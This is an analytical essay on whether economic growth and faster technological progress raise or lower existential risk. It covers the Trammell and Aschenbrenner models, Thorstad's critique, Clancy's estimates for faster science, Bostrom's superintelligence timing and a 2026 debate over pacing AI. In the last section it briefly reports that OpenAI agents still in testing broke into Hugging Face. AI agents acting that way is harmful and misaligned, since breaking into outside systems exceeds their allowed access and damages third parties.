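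Countries that don't fear each other may still rely on others to make sacrifices for safety. Suppose ten equal blocs replace the single planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Each bloc cares only about its own people and decides how much consumption to give up, and the hazard depends on the average of their decisions. A bloc then bears the full loss of the consumption it gives up but has only a tenth as much influence on the hazard. The hazard peaks at about 0.9 per cent a year, about 105 years from now instead of 25. It later declines at the same slow rate as before, but the chance of surviving for ever drops from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent.

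Free-riding delays the benefits of wealth and makes them much smaller but doesn't eliminate them, although an arms race that absorbed the extra wealth could. Better cooperation might therefore reduce risk much more than higher incomes would. In the same discussion, Philip Trammell suggested extending the 2019 model to compare the two.

Governments also seem to spend too little on safety by their own standards. Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated in 2024 that 400 billion dollars of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 per cent. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the spending would save an average of about 340,000 American lives, at about 1.2 million dollars each. American agencies usually consider a safety measure worthwhile if it costs less than about 10 million dollars per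 life saved, so the spending would pass their test even counting only Americans alive today.

The starting figure of 1.85 per cent comes from Ord's personal estimates, which may be far too high. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the spending still reduced it by the same proportion, saving each American life would cost about 12 million dollars, roughly the most that agencies accept. The case for spending more would then depend on whether people in other countries or future generations also counted.

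Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from the best policy, and that their results could then weaken or even reverse. Whether they do depends largely on how policy fails. A government that always valued safety at a tenth of its true worth would still buy more of it as its citizens grew richer, much as the ten blocs do. But if the same government spent its new wealth on riskier weapons out of fear of its rivals, growth could keep raising the hazard no matter how much its citizens valued their lives.

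## Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

Suppose two civilizations make the same inventions in the same order and take the same precautions at each stage. One needs 200 years to get from nuclear missiles to a reliable defence against them, and the other needs 100. Both end up equally rich and equally safe, but the slower one has lived with the missiles for twice as long. Speed can therefore affect the risk of catastrophe separately from wealth, even if getting richer makes nobody more willing to pay for safety.

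Whether a faster-growing civilization is better off depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. State risk persists for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals create state risk because each year with missiles ready to fire brings some chance of war. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing something new. If the first atomic test, in 1945, were going to ignite the atmosphere, reaching it sooner would not have made the world safer. Many technologies carry both risks. An experiment on a virus can go wrong while researchers are doing it, and the published method can help attackers for decades afterwards.

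### Less time at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level but doesn't change the hazard rate there.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year at today's level of technology, 0.3 per cent at the next level and zero after that. If society spends 50 years at each dangerous level, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If it moves twice as fast, spending 25 years at each, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90 per cent.

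People living through the faster version might well think faster growth was a mistake, because their chance of surviving the first 50 years would be 90 per cent, compared with 95 per cent in the slower version. But the slower society would still have its most dangerous half-century ahead of it.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast society progresses. In this model, speeding up a society that is already progressing therefore either lowers cumulative risk or leaves the chance of long-run survival unchanged. A permanent acceleration can also make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year now and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology advances by the same amount every century, the hazard falls too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. If technology instead doubles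 every century, the hazard halves every century, and the chance of surviving for ever is 87 per cent.

If technology permanently stops advancing at a level where the annual risk of catastrophe is above zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that going backwards wouldn't help for long. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people might be safer at first, but they would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

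The benefits of a modest acceleration are small. In the simulation that includes a planner who can buy safety, the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a sudden ten-year leap in technology today, which would raise its level by about 22 per cent. The world would skip ten years of risk, a cumulative hazard of about 0.011, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The leap has to last, because a boom that raised the level of technology for only a few years would expose people to a higher hazard without getting them through the dangerous period any sooner.

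By the same arithmetic, freezing technology at today's level for ten years would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. If people used the pause to remove more than about one percentage point of some later risk, they would more than offset this loss. The business newsletter 2PM takes the theory to show that pausing only increases exposure to danger, but that holds only if the pause achieves nothing else. The result that catastrophe is certain applies only to stopping for good.

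Even if catastrophe is certain in the end, the time before it can vary greatly. Civilization would last 10,000 years on average with a constant hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, but only about 330 with a hazard of 0.3 per cent. The chance of surviving for ever is zero in both cases, but most people would surely prefer the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy if safety never becomes good enough for permanent survival.

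A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes the related objection that stagnation might be better than further growth if risk is low now and growth would make it very high before it falls. Suppose further growth adds 3 to the cumulative hazard over the next few centuries, after which the world is perfectly safe. Humanity would then have a 5 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If growth instead stopped while the hazard was 0.01 per cent a year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving another thousand years, but no chance of surviving for ever. The choice depends on how much the distant future is worth.

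### When safety keeps its own timetable

These results assume that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor. This factor represents policies and tools that make people safer over time, regardless of how fast technology grows.

Suppose the hazard starts at 10 per cent a century, and the second factor falls to a quarter of its initial value after one century, a ninth after two and a sixteenth after three. If technology grows slowly, doubling in the first three centuries, the hazard adds up to 0.2 over all time, which gives an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology instead grows eightfold in those three centuries and continues in the same way, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that its total is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever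 is zero.

Faster technological progress does not seem to speed up every kind of protection. Governments formally negotiated for nearly five years before they agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and better computers would probably not have made them trust one another sooner. Vaccines are a mixed case, because software can speed up their design but researchers still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill. Faster research is therefore less reassuring when a society's safety depends more on things like trust, habit and law.

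### Running the same experiments sooner

The simplest case of transition risk is a fixed list of dangerous experiments. If there are ten and each has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving all of them is about 90 per cent, whether they take a year or a century. Stopping halfway through the list would raise the chance of survival.

Faster progress may change how dangerous each experiment is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ* (zeta). If speed doubles, the hazard lasts half as long, so total risk rises only if the hazard more than doubles, which happens when *ζ* is greater than 1.

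| *ζ* | Hazard if speed doubles | Cumulative risk if speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as high | Stays the same |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubles |

A value above 1 is plausible if rushed researchers skip checks or start the next experiment before learning from the last, as is a value below 1 if experiments share some protection. For instance, one system that looks for new germs in sewage can guard against several experiments at once.

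Shared protection becomes more important when a planner can pay for safety. Faster progress then brings more danger at one time, so it justifies more spending, and the same spending covers everything under way. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, speed lowers cumulative risk if *ζ* is below

1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1).

That limit is 5 with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's usual values of 2 for *β* and 1.5 for *γ*. It is high largely because the model treats all protection as shared, but some is not. For example, each laboratory needs its own safety cabinets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their analysis is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk.

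If both kinds of risk are present, there may be a best speed for technological development. Suppose that living at the present level of technology carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and that developing new technology at the present pace adds 0.4 per cent a year. Suppose the added hazard grows with the square of the speed. The table shows the risk incurred while making as much progress as the world now makes in a year.

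| Pace | Time taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 6 months | 0.05% | 0.80% | 0.85% |
| Present | 1 year | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| Half | 2 years | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| A quarter | 4 years | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| A tenth | 10 years | 1.00% | 0.04% | 1.04% |

Here the safest pace is half the present one. If development added a risk of only 0.025 per cent a year, the safest pace would be twice the present one. In the newer version of their paper, which 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk, but it could be well below today's.

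*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates of both kinds of risk from Ord's book *The Precipice* to argue for delaying superintelligence. It estimates that a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent of natural risk. Nuclear war, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, would add another 0.001 per cent. Even if the 1 per cent is a relative reduction in a one in ten risk, the delay would remove 0.1 percentage points, about 90 times what it adds.

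But at the hazard of 0.1 per cent a year used in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the gain and the loss would cancel out. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how dangerous the world is without the new technology. That danger depends heavily on engineered pandemics, whose risk Ord puts at 1 in 30 this century, or about 0.03 per cent a year, far more than nuclear war and natural risks combined.

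### Why expect the danger to end?

Hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if the period ends. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that civilizations on many worlds discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn to limit what they do or perish. He called this stage the time of perils. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. Ord calls what should come afterwards "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

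One reason the danger might end is that civilization could reach what Bostrom calls technological maturity, a level of technology that allows nearly the highest economic productivity and control over nature that are physically possible. A mature civilization would have few important inventions left to make, so most transition risk would be over. But state risk could remain, since such a civilization would presumably know how to make the most destructive weapons possible and would still need some way to stop people from using them.

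In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall as far or as fast as believers in a time of perils need it to. He supposes that existential risk is now 20 per cent per century and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. If risk stays at 20 per cent in later centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because a catastrophe would probably follow soon anyway. The next table gives his results, in centuries of life, if risk instead drops after a perilous period.

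| Length of perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% per century | 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on surviving it. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have.

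The largest benefit in the table requires the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 within two centuries. Thorstad finds no good reason to expect this. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Sagan hoped humanity would become wiser, and Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad says neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much.

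Thorstad uses unity to illustrate the difficulty. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people joined a world government, its leaders would care about 20 times as many people as before, so they should value reducing existential risk at most 20 times as highly. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. This calculation leaves out that a united world would have no rival states to arm against. Thorstad is still right that needing a virtue doesn't make humanity likely to acquire it.

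The growth models don't provide that support either. After the peak in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard falls by only 0.4 per cent of its level each year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold fall would take about 1,900 years. Thorstad doesn't consider whether AI could end the danger much sooner, for instance if a single power used it to manage every other risk, because he thinks the question is too large for his paper.

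Even weak evidence that the danger will end matters, because a cut in risk is worth far more if it does. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the top right-hand cell of the table is correct, that chance alone gives the cut an expected value of 1.6 centuries, or 16 times its value if the danger never ends. The same reasoning applies to the speed of growth. Survival can be permanent only if the danger ends, so someone who cares mainly about permanent survival should choose the speed that works best in that case, while someone who also cares about the next few centuries has to consider the other cases too.

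### An estimate for faster science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) tries to quantify the choice. Clancy imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions work better. People become healthier and richer sooner, but the knowledge needed to engineer a deadly virus also arrives sooner. AI companies may be working on defences at a pace that the grants don't affect. In that case, the grants could speed up the arrival of the virus but not the defences, much as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

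Before any new dangers are counted, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good in Clancy's preferred model as a dollar given to someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year. If no catastrophe can end civilization, faster science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers it creates kill more than roughly 0.15 per cent of people every year, or about 12 million people a year today. The forecasts Clancy uses are far lower.

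Those forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists in various risks, debated and revised their answers. The table gives their final median estimates of the chance that, before each date, a germ would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period.

| Type of germ | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
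| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The specialists' answers weakly suggest that the dangerous period will end. For engineered germs, they imply a risk of about 0.35 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050 but only about 0.05 per cent a year afterwards. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller decline. Both are weak evidence, since few people think carefully about how their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 fit together.

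The two groups disagree far more about extinction. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, people shouldn't speed up science if the specialists are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right and everything else in the calculation stays the same, that threshold rises to about 14,000 years.

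Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates because they have a record of accurate short-term predictions. But nobody has a record of predicting extinction, and forecasters of both kinds later underestimated how soon AI would match expert virologists on a written test. His most useful result is that, on these forecasts, the danger of ordinary pandemics, even bad ones, doesn't outweigh the benefits of science. The argument for slowing science therefore rests almost entirely on a small chance of extinction.

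### Could people choose to stop?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) attribute assumptions behind much of this debate to a "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. They object that its followers treat technology as both the main threat and the main solution, and assume that nobody can stop its advance. Researchers who make these assumptions may recommend more technology for problems that people could avoid by not developing a technology in the first place.

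Cremer and Kemp also object to the goal of technological maturity. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes technology permanently levelling off before maturity. A world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would then be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree with this, and that the values of a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide which futures count as disasters.

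People have sometimes held back from developing a technology, although the belief that technology can't be stopped has a long history. As Clancy recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that banning invention would go against the whole spirit of the industrial age. In 1974, however, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different species, and their colleagues largely complied until a conference in California produced safety rules the next year. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, though Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996.

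Such cases show that restraint is possible when a technology offers little military or commercial advantage, but they give less reason to expect it when the advantage is large. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

Another reply to Cremer and Kemp, based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, is that stopping is unsafe if the present level of technology is already dangerous. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the peaceful world in Cremer and Kemp's example would need a total hazard of about one in 1.4 billion a year. Asteroids and volcanoes alone probably pose a greater risk than that, unless people develop better protection. This reply doesn't address the objection about values, though, because someone could reasonably prefer 10,000 good years to a gamble on reaching the stars.

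Believers in progress similarly respond to Bostrom's urn argument by saying that a civilization that stops developing technology also gives up the inventions that would have protected it. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that a civilization can prepare for unforeseen dangers only by learning more. Past societies died of plagues and famines that later knowledge would have prevented.

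This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that people will gain protective knowledge in time. In the easy nukes story, they might eventually find a defence against homemade bombs, but they would have to survive until then. Protective technology can also create new risks. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection systems, which Ord thinks could be more dangerous than the asteroids because someone might use them to steer one towards the Earth.

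### Risky surgery

Most of these arguments are about humanity's survival over very long periods. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks instead what would be best for people already alive. Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for a fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

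In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody at once, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent. It also depends heavily on how people value the distant future. If they discount each later year of life by 3 per cent, the 97 per cent becomes about 44 per cent.

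Raising average life expectancy is also a low standard for such a gamble. With *x* just below 97 per cent, everyone would almost certainly die at once, with a small chance of living for centuries instead. Many people would refuse those odds even if the gamble didn't shorten their lives on average.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best delay turns out to be longest when safety improves at a middling pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting gains little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. On his assumptions about lifespans, and with a 20 per cent risk today, the best delays are roughly:

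| Yearly fall in the risk of a launch | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The delays are short because about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting in this model. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity would not count those deaths, so their only reason to hurry would be the background risk of an existential catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful launch removes it, the best delay in the middle row rises from about 3 years to about 17.

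According to a note in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom originally meant to analyse the timing from this second viewpoint as well, but he left that for later work that he might never do. He adds that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors. His paper therefore makes a strong case that delay harms people, but it doesn't settle how long the world should wait.

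In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing AI quickly until it is nearly capable enough, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### The dispute over pacing AI

In January 2026, Amodei described powerful AI as a rite of passage that a civilization must survive to reach adulthood, an idea close to Sagan's. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks would have time to keep up. He still expects AI to create "a world of abundance and empowerment" and to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

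He said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

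Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk from AI, if developers used the time well. At the earlier hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting two years would add 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, slowing down would improve humanity's chance of survival even if it lowered that risk only to 9.7 per cent. Someone who accepts Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theory could therefore consistently support Amodei's proposal.

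Amodei, however, wants to slow down before reaching the most capable systems, whereas Bostrom would usually hurry to them and pause there. Amodei thinks safety researchers already have plenty to study, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If researchers can learn what they need only from more advanced models, an early pause would waste much of the time it gained.

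The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. But Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents OpenAI was still testing.

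Governments were less willing to accept a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to say this, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

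A pause by careful developers could backfire if others took the lead. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 15 per cent chance. If the careless developer has a one in ten chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 6 per cent. A pause that cut the careful developer's risk to 3 per cent would still increase the overall risk if it gave the careless developer more than a one in four chance of finishing first. This is why Amodei wants companies and eventually countries to slow down together, and why outsiders have to be able to check that they do.

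In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Like Cremer and Kemp, he denies that any particular future for technology is inevitable, and he argues that regulation can change which uses of technology are profitable.

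In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the speed of progress affects the danger mainly by changing how much care developers have time to take. A law that slowed development without requiring that care would then do little to reduce the danger, and requiring it might itself slow development.
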